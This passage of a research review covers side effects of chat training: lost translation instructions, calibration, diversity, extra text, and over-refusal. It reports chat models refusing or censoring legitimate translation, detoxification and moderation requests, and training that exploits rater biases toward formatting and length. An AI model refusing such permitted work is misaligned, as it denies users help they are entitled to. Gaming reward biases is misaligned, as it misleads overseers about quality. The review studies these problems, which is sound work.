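| With 800 general examples and 1,600 on formality and gender | 87.0 | 60.6 | 67.0 |
| The same, but with different wording in the added instructions | 87.0 | 60.9 | 33.7 |

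The model gained one COMET point but lost 11 points on general benchmarks and more than half of its score on translation instructions. Elastic weight consolidation prevented nearly all of the general loss but hardly any of the loss on instructions, so a developer who checked only general benchmarks would have concluded that the model was almost unharmed.

Scholz and colleagues suggest that the fine-tuned model follows the instructions less well because they apply to translation itself. In their account, training on translations constantly changes the weights that handle formality or gender, but tends to change those needed for mathematics less. They did not track individual weights, so this remains a hypothesis.

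Only the added examples of formality and gender preserved most of the score. Their success depended on using the same wording in training and testing, so the model had partly memorized the prompts. Training on one instruction also did not improve accuracy on another. After training on translations alone, accuracy was 17.8% on gender and 56.1% on formality. Adding only gender examples raised accuracy on gender to 77.9%, but accuracy on formality was slightly lower, at 53.7%.

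This result is less hopeful than the one with news documents. Differences in the tests may explain part of the gap. Stap and colleagues put five examples of the desired style in the prompt, which a model can imitate, while Scholz and colleagues gave only an instruction. The second study also used over ten times as many translation pairs.

How much a model forgets does not seem to depend on how much it learns from the new data. In smaller experiments with a 1-billion-parameter Llama model, Scholz and colleagues raised the COMET score by 25.9 points for Amharic to English but by only 4.9 for Spanish to English. The general average fell by similar amounts, 6.3 points for Amharic and 7.0 for Spanish. Fine-tuning may therefore not be worth the loss for languages that a model already translates well.

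Including translation data can also preserve translation quality while a model learns something else. In *On Instruction-Finetuning Neural Machine Translation Models*, Raunak, Grundkiewicz and Junczys-Dowmunt (2024) taught a conventional English–German translation system to follow more than 30 instructions, such as "informal" or "past tense". They used two ordinary translation pairs for every instruction example. The system's score on ordinary translation rose by 0.3 points to 61.9 on ChrF, which measures how many character sequences a translation shares with a reference. When they left out the ordinary pairs, translation got worse. Their system has only 225 million parameters and had learned only translation, so a chat model may need a different mixture. Ouyang and colleagues similarly mixed pretraining text into InstructGPT's reinforcement learning.

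## Refusals on translation and other text tasks

A chat model that translates well may still refuse to translate a particular text. For example, a moderator might ask for an English translation of a Thai post to check whether it is abusive. The model may refuse because the request contains the same kind of language as the harmful requests in its safety training, even though the moderator wants to act against abuse. It may also refuse to classify an offensive post or rewrite it politely.

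Earlier translation systems had no safety training and translated whatever text they received. Slator's *Meta Toxicity in Multilingual MT at Scale*, a trade press article, quotes researchers who think a system should still translate toxic language faithfully and add none of its own. The GDELT Project's *Discrimination, Bias & Western Utopia In LLM-Based Machine Translation* complains that language models now refuse to translate news articles that conflict with the values trained into them.

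Im, Yuan and Färber (2026), in *Analyzing Bias in False Refusal Behavior of Large Language Models*, define a false refusal by the task and not by how toxic the text is. For a request $x$, let $g(x)=1$ if the task itself is unacceptable, for example because it incites harm, and $g(x)=0$ if it is legitimate. Let $r(M(x))=1$ if the model $M$ refuses. The false refusals are then

$$F=\{x : g(x)=0 \ \text{and}\ r(M(x))=1\}$$

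By this definition, refusing to help someone remove the hate from a post is always a mistake. But a model can be right to refuse to translate a bomb-making manual, even though someone else wrote it, because the translation is as dangerous as the original.

### Why refusals spread to legitimate requests

Lu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Discern Truth from Falsehood*, offer an explanation for false refusals in general. When a model trains on a toxic prompt $x$ paired with a refusal $y$, the probability that it gives the same refusal to another prompt $x'$ changes roughly in proportion to a similarity $K$:

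$$\Delta P(y\mid x')\propto K(x',x)$$

$K$ is large when the model's outputs for the two prompts depend on the same weights in similar ways. Lu and colleagues followed the recipe from *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs*, fine-tuning three base models on 20,000 ordinary instructions and 1,000 toxic prompts paired with safe refusals. The two larger models then answered more than 90% of toxic prompts safely. But all three refused over 20% of harmless prompts that only sound dangerous, such as a question about how to "kill" a Python process. The similarity between the toxic prompts and these harmless ones was high before training and stayed high throughout.

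In the smallest model, the probability of refusing an ordinary question about how hurricanes form rose to about 10% during the early and middle part of training. A request to translate a hateful post probably resembles the toxic prompts much more closely, since it contains toxic text, though Lu and colleagues did not test this.

### Refusals in translation

Refusals are rare on general text. *MultiSlav* (Kot, Koszowski and colleagues, 2025) had several systems translate 997 sentences in all 20 directions between English, Czech, Polish, Slovak and Slovene. GPT-3.5 returned an empty output 109 times (0.55%) and Google's PaLM-2 did so 23 times (0.12%). Kot and colleagues read all of these cases and found subjects such as racial stereotypes, sexual content, drugs and explosives.

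The target language also mattered. The harmless sentence "When the official arrived, the apartment exploded" was translated from English into Polish, but the request for a Czech translation triggered a content filter. Google Translate returned a translation for every input, and its average COMET score of 90.5 was close to PaLM-2's 90.7 and above GPT-3.5's 89.8. An empty output can come from a separate filter around the model, so these counts do not measure the effect of safety training alone.

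Offensive text causes more refusals. It can also lead to a milder failure, in which the model translates the text but censors it. Nishimwe and colleagues describe this in their study of social media posts. For example, the model might replace "killed" with "harmed" when translating a joke about having nearly "killed myself after that boring game". The human translators of all four collections in the study were told to keep profanity, so a censored translation differs from the reference even though the model did not refuse.

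Researchers at Meta studied refusals to translate offensive text in *Translate, then Detect* (2025). They wanted to find toxic posts in 17 languages by translating posts into English and running an English toxicity classifier on the translations. When a model refuses to translate a post, the classifier scores the refusal message instead.

The researchers compared Llama 3.1 8B Instruct with a copy they had fine-tuned for five epochs on the translation examples in TowerBlocks, a multilingual training set. They counted an output as a refusal if a classifier called Minos put the probability of refusal above 0.95. The fine-tuned copy refused less often in every language. Refusal rates differed so widely between languages that the paper's chart uses three separate scales.

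To check the detector, annotators read up to 5% of the flagged outputs in each dataset, with a minimum of ten. The table gives the share that were actual refusals.

| Language | Flagged outputs that were refusals |
|---|---|
| Thai | 100% |
| German | 100% |
| Malayalam | 75% |
| Ukrainian | 70% |
| Levantine Arabic | 40% |

In Levantine Arabic, most of the flagged outputs that annotators checked were not refusals, so the original model's measured refusal rate there is probably too high. The fine-tuned copy produced a valid translation of every text in the sample. This is good evidence that translation tuning removes most refusals, but the annotators checked only outputs that Minos had flagged, so they could not find refusals it had missed.

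Toxicity detection improved in 11 of the 17 languages, mostly those with a lot of text on the web. The researchers measured it by AUC, the probability that a system scores a random toxic post above a random harmless one. Fewer refusals may explain only part of the gain, because the tuning could also have improved the translations. In six languages, including Hindi and Hebrew, even the best translation-based system scored between 0.44 and 0.49, below the 0.5 expected from guessing, so small changes in those languages mean little.

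### Refusals in rewriting and question answering

Im and colleagues measured refusals on a task meant to reduce harm. They asked nine models to "detoxify" hateful or offensive posts while preserving their meaning, using three English datasets totaling about 47,000 posts. Refusal rates ranged from about 3% to 32%. Mixtral, an open model from Mistral, had the lowest rate on one dataset (3.7%) and the highest on another (32.5%), so refusal rates depended as much on the posts as on the model.

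These rates include partial refusals, in which the model rewrites the post but adds moral advice, so the share of posts that a model declined outright must be lower. A user can still get a usable result from a partial refusal by deleting the advice.

Models refused more often when a post was more toxic, while its length and grammar made little difference. The group it attacked also mattered. For each category $c$ of target, Im and colleagues divided its share of the false refusals by its share of the original posts:

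$$R_c=\frac{p_c^{\text{refused}}}{p_c^{\text{all}}}$$

A ratio above 1 means that models refuse such posts disproportionately often. Averaged over models and datasets, the ratio was 1.63 for nationality, 1.49 for religion and 1.36 for political ideology, but 0.81 for gender and sex. People trying to clean up abuse about nationality or religion would therefore get less help. But the ratios are not adjusted for toxicity, so some groups may rank high because posts about them are more toxic.

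Five of the models were also asked to rewrite posts in other languages. Gemma 2 9B refused more than 40% of the Spanish posts, while GPT-4o mini refused only 0.44% of the Chinese ones. Im and colleagues suspect that models often fail to recognize unsafe Chinese text. If so, a low refusal rate partly reflects weak safety training. But each language's posts came from a different dataset, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of language from the effect of content.

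Refusals are much rarer on medical questions. *HealMed* (2026) tested nine languages and counted an output as a refusal only if it explicitly declined and gave no useful information. GPT-4o refused 0.44% of questions overall, with none in English, German or Spanish but 1.5% in Swahili and 2.0% in Zulu. The newer GPT-5.4 refused 0.06%, and Gemini 3 Flash refused none. The figures for recent models are encouraging, but medical questions contain far less to trigger a refusal than hate speech does.

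### How refusals escape detection

The simplest way to find refusals is to search for phrases such as "I cannot", but this misses refusals in other languages. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) reports this problem in the training data for a safety classifier. Several models translated harmful prompts and harmless counterparts from English into 46 languages. They typically refused 5% to 20% of the harmful prompts in each language, and more in languages with little training text. An English keyword filter let one Swahili refusal through with a harmless label. Enough such errors would train the classifier on refusals instead of translations.

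The developers replaced the filter with one that compares meanings. A multilingual model turns each output $y$ into a vector $e(y)$, and the filter compares it with the vectors of 16 standard refusals $r_i$. It discards the output if

$$\max_i \cos\big(e(y),e(r_i)\big)>0.72$$

The cosine is close to 1 when two texts have similar meanings. Refusals in various languages scored between 0.85 and 0.95, and real translations between 0.40 and 0.61, so both groups were far from the threshold. A faithful translation of a sentence like "I'm sorry, I can't help you" would presumably still score as a refusal.

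Another option is to have a language model judge whether outputs are refusals. *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion* (2026), a study in which models edited social media posts, found that this worked better than matching keywords. The judge, Llama 3.1 70B, did not count an output as a refusal if it could itself be a social media post, even if it moralized. Im and colleagues counted added moral advice as a refusal, so the refusal rates in the two studies are not comparable.

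Models used as judges also need to be checked against human judgment. Im and colleagues had two people label 200 outputs, and the two agreed on 94.5% of them. Their judge model, Microsoft's Phi-4, agreed with people less closely, but well enough for the researchers to use it on the full data. The developers of HaloGuard used a model to check whether translations had kept the harmful intent of the original. It rejected 29 of 30 Amharic translations that manual review found accurate, so they stopped using it for Amharic and some other African languages.

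### Refusals by base models

Language models refuse some harmful requests even before chat fine-tuning. Three base models, Qwen 1.5 0.5B, Gemma 2 9B and LLaMA 1 7B, refused 48% of 100 harmful instructions on average, compared with 90% for their chat versions. The prompts labeled the speakers as user and assistant, and in such a dialogue a refusal is a plausible continuation after a harmful request.

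Gemma 2 and Qwen 1.5 could have learned to refuse from ChatGPT conversations in their pretraining data. LLaMA 1's data is older than ChatGPT, yet the model also refused about half the requests. Its refusals were shorter and blunter than those of its chat version, and some were statements that it did not understand or could not help. Pythia 12B, another older base model, refused 13% of harmful requests when the prompt had a plain user-and-assistant layout, and all of them when the prompt also described a helpful and polite assistant.

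In Gemma and Qwen, the base and chat versions seem to use the same internal signal for refusing. Adding the chat version's signal to the base version's activations made the base version refuse more often. Safety training therefore seems to strengthen an existing tendency, at least in these two models.

None of these tests involved translation. A prompt that only lists sentence pairs has no assistant in it, so a base model is unlikely to continue it with a refusal. To measure how many refusals fine-tuning adds to a translation task, evaluators would also need to count the base model's refusals in the same prompt layout.

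### Reducing false refusals

Lu and colleagues compared several ways to reduce refusals of harmless prompts in models with safety training. One adds training examples that pair harmless but dangerous-sounding prompts with helpful answers. Two others, SCANS and Surgical, adjust the model's internal activations while it runs. Their own method, DCR, adds a stage before safety training that uses 250 harmless-sounding prompts and 500 toxic ones to train the model to represent the two kinds differently in a middle layer. Later training to refuse toxic prompts should then cause fewer refusals of harmless ones.

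All figures in the table are percentages. "Answered" is the share of harmless-sounding prompts that the model answered, averaged over four benchmarks not used in training. "Safe" is the share of safe responses to 938 toxic prompts. "Quality" is how often GPT-4o mini preferred the model's answers to those of the model with safety training alone, so 50 means a tie.

| Remedy | Qwen2.5 7B: answered | Safe | Quality | Llama 3 8B: answered | Safe | Quality |
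|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 72.0 | 95 | 50.0 | 81.8 | 93 | 50.0 |
| Harmless-sounding prompts added | 77.5 | 95 | 49.9 | 81.8 | 91 | 49.7 |
| SCANS | 82.5 | 94 | 45.5 | 88.3 | 88 | 45.5 |
| Surgical | 88.0 | 93 | 35.7 | 79.3 | 91 | 46.2 |
| DCR | 88.0 | 94 | 45.8 | 91.5 | 91 | 46.0 |

DCR gives the best overall trade-off, with models answering many more prompts and losing one or two points in safety. But it also lowered Llama's accuracy on OpenBookQA, a school science test, from 45% to 39%. SCANS reduced safety the most. On the smallest model, Qwen2.5 1.5B, it lowered the share of safe responses from 72% to 65%, while DCR raised it to 81%.

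These results may not carry over to translation or rewriting. The remedies teach a model to tell harmless-sounding prompts from toxic ones, but a request to translate a hateful post contains toxic text. A model that is better at recognizing such text could even refuse these requests more often. To avoid this, it would also have to learn to judge the task separately from the text.

Fine-tuning directly on translation removed most refusals in the Meta study. The researchers did not report whether the fine-tuned model still refused other kinds of harmful requests. A model that translates everything would presumably translate harmful text, such as a bomb-making manual. Tuning on translations can also weaken general skills, as the experiments with a million Spanish–English sentence pairs showed.

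A developer can also leave the chat model unchanged and use another system to translate texts it is likely to refuse. *Aligning Large Language Models to Low-Resource Languages through LLM-Based Selective Translation* (Paul, Kamath and colleagues, 2025) took this approach when translating English training data into Hindi. The data included unsafe requests that would teach a model when to refuse, and chat models often refuse to translate such requests. A safety classifier picked out the unsafe examples, about 5% of the data, and Google Cloud Translation translated them. The drawback is that conventional translation systems often corrupt code and formatting that the chat model would preserve. This arrangement also removes the model's refusal as a safeguard, so whoever runs it has to decide which texts it should translate.

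## Poorer calibration and less varied output

Chat training can make a model's confidence a worse guide to whether it is right, and can make its repeated answers to the same request more alike. Unlike a refusal, these side effects show up only across many answers, and accuracy scores don't measure them.

### Measuring calibration

A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that answers it gives 70% probability are right about 70% of the time. On a multiple-choice question, the confidence is the probability of the chosen letter divided by the total probability of all the letters on offer. Evaluators sort the answers into groups by confidence, often ten, and calculate the expected calibration error (ECE):

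$$\mathrm{ECE}=\sum_m \frac{n_m}{N}\,|a_m-c_m|$$

Here $n_m$ is the number of answers in group $m$, $N$ is the total number of answers, $a_m$ is the share of answers in the group that are right, and $c_m$ is the model's average confidence in them. Suppose a model answers 100 questions. It is 90% confident in 60 answers, of which 45 (75%) are right, and 60% confident in the other 40, of which 22 (55%) are right. The ECE is 0.6 × 15 + 0.4 × 5 = 11 percentage points.

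This model's accuracy is 67%. If it were 67% confident in every answer, its ECE would be zero, but its confidence would no longer help anyone decide which answers to check. *Just Ask for Calibration* (2023) points out this weakness of ECE.

The best-known example of lost calibration is in OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). RLHF barely changed the model's average score on multiple-choice exam questions, which was 73.7% before and 74.0% after. But the post-trained model was significantly worse calibrated on part of MMLU, where the base model's confidence had closely matched its accuracy.

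OpenAI disclosed little about GPT-4's training, but open models provide more evidence about which training stage worsens calibration. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) compared three versions of Mistral 7B. The base and SFT versions were better calibrated than the one trained on pairs of better and worse answers with direct preference optimization (DPO). Pretraining and SFT reward a model for matching the frequencies in its data, but DPO does not. Base models were well calibrated when they answered mathematics questions immediately but poorly calibrated when they wrote out their reasoning first, so a fair comparison of base and fine-tuned models has to let both reason first or neither.

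### How a slight preference becomes near-certainty

For two answers $A$ and $B$ to the same prompt, the ideal solution to the RLHF objective satisfies

$$\frac{\pi^{\text{RL}}(A)}{\pi^{\text{RL}}(B)}=\frac{\pi^{\text{SFT}}(A)}{\pi^{\text{SFT}}(B)}\;e^{(r_A-r_B)/\beta}$$

Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026), in *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, note that RLHF with a KL penalty can turn a small gap in reward into a strong preference. If 55% of raters prefer answer $A$ to answer $B$, the reward for $A$ is about 0.2 higher. Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*, set $\beta$, the strength of the KL penalty, to 0.05. At that value, the odds of $A$ over $B$ grow by a factor of about 55, so two answers that were equally likely before training would then have probabilities of 98% and 2%. DPO is designed to reach the same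 solution.

Xiao, Hou and colleagues (2025), in *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models*, argue that this habit carries over to multiple-choice questions, where the model puts nearly all its probability on one letter, whether or not that answer is correct. This is plausible, but their experiments test fixes more than causes. They also call the problem universal, but they chose four models with notably poor calibration and left out Meta's official Llama 3.1 8B, which was already decently calibrated.

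### Restoring calibration

A simple repair, temperature scaling, divides the model's raw scores $z_i$ for the options by a number $T$ before converting them to probabilities:

$$p_i=\frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

With two options and $T=2$, a confidence of 90% becomes 75%. The options keep their ranking, so accuracy doesn't change. Xiao and colleagues compared this with fine-tuning on 3,000 multiple-choice questions and their correct answers. The table shows results, in percent, on 2,000 other questions from the same three benchmarks.

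| Model | ECE before | ECE after temperature scaling | ECE after fine-tuning | Accuracy before and after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B (Tülu version) | 19.5 | 11.3 | 2.4 | 62.3 → 64.1 |
| Vicuna 7B | 14.2 | 6.0 | 3.8 | 43.4 → 44.8 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 15.6 | 6.7 | 5.4 | 62.1 → 66.1 |
| Mistral 7B | 20.1 | 8.0 | 6.5 | 63.3 → 65.1 |

On science questions from a benchmark left out of training, fine-tuning was clearly better than temperature scaling for OLMo 2 and Mistral but not for the other two models. Scores on two tests of chat quality changed by at most 1.3 points. It therefore seems possible to restore calibration on multiple-choice questions with little change in chat quality, though Xiao and colleagues did not test longer answers.

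Poor calibration matters in a cascade, where a cheap model answers first and passes a question to a more expensive one when its confidence is low. *Rational Tuning of LLM Cascades via Probabilistic Modeling* (2025) found that GPT-4o mini was 100% confident on 45.7% of MMLU questions, and GPT-4o on 22.7%. A separate correction reduced GPT-4o's expected calibration error (ECE) to 4.8% or less on every benchmark, but a correction based on confidence alone cannot rank answers that all started at 100%.

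Another option is to ask the model to state its confidence in words. In *Just Ask for Calibration*, GPT-4's stated confidence was better calibrated than its token probabilities, even after temperature scaling. *CALIBER* (2026) uses reinforcement learning to train models to state their confidence, rewarding accurate estimates both before and after they reason. It gave the best trade-off among the methods tested on a 7-billion-parameter model and was among the best on a 30-billion-parameter one. *Unlocking the Pre-Trained Model as a Dual-Alignment Calibrator for Post-Trained LLMs* (2026) instead uses the base model to correct the chat model's confidence, without changing any weights.

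These repairs have not removed the cause. According to *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026), standard post-training still degrades calibration. Most benchmarks score "I don't know" as zero, the same as a wrong answer, so guessing can raise a model's score but never lower it. The chat format may also contribute, because instruction-tuned models are more confident in an answer when it is presented as their own than when it comes from a user.

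### Where variety falls

Kirk and colleagues fine-tuned LLaMA 7B to summarize Reddit posts, first with SFT and then with RLHF, and sampled 16 summaries of each of 500 posts. After RLHF, summaries of the same post were much more alike in wording and meaning. A third measure, based on how often sentences from different summaries contradict each other, showed no meaningful difference. GPT-4, used in place of human judges, rated the RLHF summaries higher.

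The formula above doesn't fully explain the loss of variety. It predicts that a stronger KL penalty (a larger $\beta$) would preserve variety, but when Kirk and colleagues tried this, variety fell further, and so did quality. Raters' taste may also contribute. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) cites evidence that raters favor answers to which a base model already assigns high probability, even when the alternatives are equally correct.

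Kirk and colleagues compared RLHF only with SFT. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, started from the base model and tested 13 versions of Olmo 3 7B on 15 tasks. They sampled $K=16$ outputs per prompt, turned each output $y_i$ into a vector $e_i$ that represents its meaning, and averaged the distances between all pairs:

$$D=\frac{2}{K(K-1)}\sum_{i<j}\big(1-\cos(e_i,e_j)\big)$$

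The table shows how much of the base model's variety each stage removed or added, in percentage points.

| Version | SFT | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Variety left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think (reasons before answering) | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct (answers directly) | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero (reinforcement learning only) | – | – | −7 | 93% |

SFT caused the largest loss of variety in both Think and Instruct. The SFT data for Think came from only two other models, and Karouzos and colleagues recommend using more. The Instruct results partly support this. Instruct's SFT started from the Think model after SFT, used answers from a wider range of sources, and recovered a median of 40% of the lost variety. But the two datasets also differ in format and content, so the number of source models may not be the reason for the recovery.

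SFT doesn't always reduce variety. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* found that some models' output is too varied to begin with, and that SFT can bring variety closer to that of the training data whether it starts too high or too low. In *I've Seen How This Goes* (2026), however, the variety of OLMo 2 7B's output fell at every stage, from the base model through SFT and DPO to the final model.

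Part of the loss of variety in Olmo 3 comes from the removal of wrong answers. When Karouzos and colleagues compared only correct outputs, 57% to 64% of the loss remained in mathematics, but less than 10% remained on the coding test HumanEval. The RL-Zero models kept their variety but solved only 50% to 61% of GSM8K problems, compared with 93% for Think. In creative writing, 16 stories from the base model were equivalent to about 6.9 distinct stories, compared with about 2.6 for 16 stories from Think or Instruct. However, a judge model chose the Think and Instruct stories over the base model's more than 97% of the time.

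### Random numbers, games and poems

Some tasks require unpredictable answers. West and Potts (2025), in *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity*, compared the Llama 3.1 base model with four chat versions. They asked each model for a random whole number from 0 to 10 until they had 1,500 valid answers. Meta's own chat model chose 7 most of the time. The base model also chose 7 more often than any other number, but its answers were spread much more evenly. When asked for ten numbers in a row, the chat models tended to avoid repeats, which a random sequence usually contains.

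The models also played 500 ten-round games of rock paper scissors and a game of choosing a hiding place. Their opponent was a program that saw the probability of each move and countered the most likely one. The table gives the percentage of wins minus the percentage of losses for the 70-billion-parameter models.

| Player | Rock paper scissors | Hide and seek |
|---|---|---|
| Perfectly random player | 0.0 | 71.4 |
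| Base model | −15.0 | 51.0 |
| Tülu 3, after SFT | −21.3 | 6.2 |
| Tülu 3, after DPO | −34.0 | −30.2 |
| Tülu 3, final version | −33.6 | −33.6 |
| Meta's chat model | −50.1 | −38.0 |

A real opponent would have to work out the model's habits from its moves, so these losses would probably be smaller in ordinary play. A model with access to a random number generator could avoid them altogether.

People compared pairs of four-line poems by a base model and two chat models on four topics. The base model won on originality for all four topics, while the chat models won on pleasantness for all four and on overall preference for three. Preference was correlated with pleasantness (0.34) but not with originality (−0.08). This suggests that training on human preferences can favor pleasant poems over original ones, though the test included only 60 poems.

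### Who is affected

Low variety is useful when a question has one right answer, such as a sum or a medicine's dose. West and Potts add that predictable models may be safer in competitive settings, where unpredictability can aid deception.

Less varied output is a bigger problem for people who sample many answers. One common method, majority voting, takes the most frequent of several answers. With 16 samples per problem on GSM8K, it raised the Olmo 3 base model's accuracy by 24 points and Think's by only 0.4, though Think had little room to improve. Algebra problems allow a fairer comparison, because an RL-Zero model and Think with its reasoning turned off both scored about 49% on them. The RL-Zero model's correct answers were twice as varied, and voting raised its score by 15 points, compared with 7 for Think. On TruthfulQA, voting lowered every model's accuracy because the most common answer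 was often the misconception.

Less varied output can also hinder later training. Reinforcement learning with GRPO compares several answers to the same problem and learns from the differences in their rewards. *SFT Overtraining Predicts Rank Inversion via Entropy Collapse Under RLVR* (2026) describes a 3-billion-parameter coding model in which longer SFT improved the first answer but made the answers so similar that their rewards differed too little for reinforcement learning to learn much. Adding a KL penalty did not help.

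Researchers who use models to simulate survey respondents need the answers to vary as much as people's do. If 60% of people say yes and a model always says yes, the total variation distance between them is 0.4, the share of the model's answers that would have to change to match people's. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) compared base and chat models on five target distributions. The chat model's average distance from the targets was greater than the base model's by 0.15 for Llama 3.1 8B, 0.26 for Mistral 7B and 0.34 for Qwen2.5 7B. In *The Limits of Simulated Societies* (2026), GPT-4o's answers did not vary on one question that divided real respondents.

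Switching to a base model solves only part of the problem. *SimBench* (2025) found that base models imitate survey answers more accurately than chat models when people disagree, but less accurately when people agree. Base models also give many more invalid answers, according to *Social Bias or Social Desirability?* (2026), and some of their extra variation may be noise.

Dierking and colleagues tested whether a model can still express a view it no longer gives by default. They fine-tuned three models towards one side of cultural disagreements, such as individualism against collectivism. The models increasingly took that side and became worse at arguing the other side when told to. In most failures, they could no longer tell which answer matched the requested view. Brief training on that recognition task restored much of the lost ability and left the default view mostly unchanged. However,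 the initial fine-tuning was deliberately one-sided, while ordinary chat training mixes many aims.

### Getting variety back

In verbalized sampling, a user asks for several answers at once, each with a probability, and then picks one at random according to those probabilities. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) illustrates the method with a request for five jokes about coffee. The same idea works for simulated surveys, where asking a chat model for the whole distribution of answers more than halved the error.

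Karouzos and colleagues conclude that prompting or sampling methods alone cannot solve the problem. Their experiment supports only the narrower claim that turning off Think's reasoning does not restore variety. They did not try other methods, such as verbalized sampling.

Other remedies change the training. *Curiosity-Driven Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) adds a reward for novelty. The resulting models gave more varied answers than models trained with ordinary RLHF, and GPT-4 scored their answers higher. DivPO, one of several methods listed in *Alignment Tuning for Large Language Models* (2026), selects training examples to keep good but rare answers. Dierking and colleagues let the developer set how often each viewpoint should appear, then train the model to maximize reward while staying close to that mix. This requires someone to decide what the right mix is.

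## Extra text around the answer and how to suppress it

Extra text is anything in an output besides the requested answer. A person reading a chat can skip a greeting, but a program that turns each output into a subtitle will display it. The table gives invented examples for a request to translate the French "je m'ennuie" into English.

| Kind | Example |
|---|---|
| Greeting | Of course! Here is your translation: I'm bored. |
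| Explanation | I'm bored. (The French verb is reflexive.) |
| Several alternatives | I'm bored. Or, if it happens gradually: I'm getting bored. |
| Safety note | I'm bored. If you often feel this way, consider talking to someone. |
| Markdown (typed marks that a chat window shows as bold text, headings or lists) | `**Translation:** I'm bored.` |
| Code fence (the Markdown sign for a block of computer code) | A line of three backticks, then "I'm bored.", then three more backticks |

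Qian and Scherrer (2026), in *TransClean*, collected 792,000 translations from 12 open models in 22 language pairs and had Claude Opus 4.6 classify the faults it found. Explanations were the most common, at about 33%, followed by alternative translations (15%), replies unrelated to the text (12%) and opening lines such as "Here is the translation" (9%). Code fences made up 3%. These percentages are rough estimates, but a second model ranked the types of fault in a similar order.

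Some additions are harder to spot. *Fabricator or dynamic translator?* (2026) describes invented content that fits the text well enough to pass for translation, and explanations that a human translator might add for foreign readers. Software that estimates translation quality missed some of the additions.

### Where extra text comes from

Models add extra text and formatting partly because the people and models that judge answers during preference training favor it. *From Lists to Emojis* (2024) found that human raters, GPT-4 and top-ranking reward models all strongly favor lists, links, bold text and emojis. Preference models also favor longer answers, even when they are no better than short ones. Biased examples making up less than 1% of the training data were enough to give a reward model a significant bias. Training then exploits the bias, because changing an answer's format is usually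 easier than improving its content. RLHF can turn a slight preference into near-certainty, so a model may use bold text almost everywhere even if raters only slightly prefer it.

This explains greetings and formatting better than it explains alternatives and notes, which may respond to a real ambiguity in the request. Preference training also doesn't always produce extra text. GPT-4 was trained with RLHF but added almost nothing to its translations in the contest that Briakou and colleagues studied.

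Base models, by contrast, often keep writing after the answer, as BLOOM did in the doorbell example. This is easier to fix, because a developer can put a separator after each solved example in the prompt and have the software stop the output when the model writes that separator.

### Extra text in the 2024 translation contest

Briakou and colleagues at Google studied outputs from the 2024 contest of the annual Conference on Machine Translation (WMT), covering eight language pairs and eight general-purpose models: Llama 3 70B, Aya 23, Command R+, Mistral Large, Phi-3 Medium, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Pro and GPT-4. The contest's prompt included three solved examples, formatted as earlier conversation turns, but had no instruction to output only the translation.

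The researchers used Gemini 1.5 Pro, which was also one of the models under test, to find refusals and comments. They showed it each source text with its output, using separate prompts for refusals, multiple translations and added notes. When they checked flagged outputs by hand, about 90% had the flagged problem. This figure is the detector's precision and does not measure how many cases it missed.

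Gemini 1.5 Pro had the most refusals and comments, followed by Mistral Large and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while GPT-4 and Aya 23 had almost none. Refusals were the most common problem. Claude was the most sensitive to harmful content and copyright, whereas Gemini and Mistral Large tended to refuse web addresses, emojis and code. Social media posts accounted for 68% of the refusals and news for 3%. Most models explained why they refused, but Phi-3 Medium and Aya 23 returned empty outputs.

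Comments mostly appeared when the source text was short and lacked context. In 83% of the outputs with comments, the model offered several translations, usually with a hint about when each would fit. The rest gave one translation with notes justifying it. For a fragment of two or three words, several options can be a sensible answer, since the text doesn't show who is speaking or to whom.

The contest's scores did not account for refusals or comments. Briakou and colleagues first ranked the models by their MetricX error scores, grouping models whose scores did not differ significantly. They then removed every segment on which any of the eight models had refused or commented (5% to 13% of the segments in each language) and ranked the models again. Gemini 1.5 Pro was in the top group for two of the eight languages in the first ranking and for six in the second. Its error score for Czech fell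 from 2.73 to 1.71, while GPT-4's barely changed, from 2.34 to 2.36.

Human ratings shifted as well. Annotators marked each error and gave it penalty points, so lower scores are better. These are the average scores for German:

| Model | All segments | Without the removed segments |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 2.20 | 1.36 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 2.28 | 1.56 |
| GPT-4 | 1.58 | 1.59 |
| Mistral Large | 1.93 | 1.82 |
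| Command R+ | 2.01 | 2.02 |
| Aya 23 | 3.09 | 3.10 |
| Llama 3 70B | 3.62 | 3.53 |

Gemini and Claude rose from the second group to the first. In Spanish, Gemini's score improved from 0.39 to 0.18, which moved it from the third group to the second. The annotators had classified the extra text as several kinds of error, including additions, omissions and "non-translation", with penalties of 5 to 25 points.

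GPT-4 translated nearly everything, and its scores stayed about the same without the removed segments, so those segments were probably not much harder to translate than the rest. Gemini and Claude must have lost many of their points there through refusals and comments. The original ranking underrates a model that offers three good translations. But removing the segments also removes the penalty for refusals, which leave a user with no translation, so the new ranking overrates models that refuse.

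### The 2025 and 2026 contests

*Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (2025) describes the next contest, in which language models featured heavily. The organizers evaluated 60 systems, including 24 language models and online services whose translations they collected themselves. Professional annotators rated the outputs for half of the 30 language pairs, mostly by marking the spans that contained errors. The systems received whole documents of several paragraphs, so there should be fewer of the fragments without context that had prompted models to offer alternatives.

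*WMT26 General MT shared task* (Kocmi, 2026) announced that the 2026 inputs would include instructions on how to translate the text. This change is not in itself a rule about extra text, but organizers could use the instructions to ask for the translation alone or for a translation with notes, which would settle in advance whether a comment is an error.

### Asking for the answer alone

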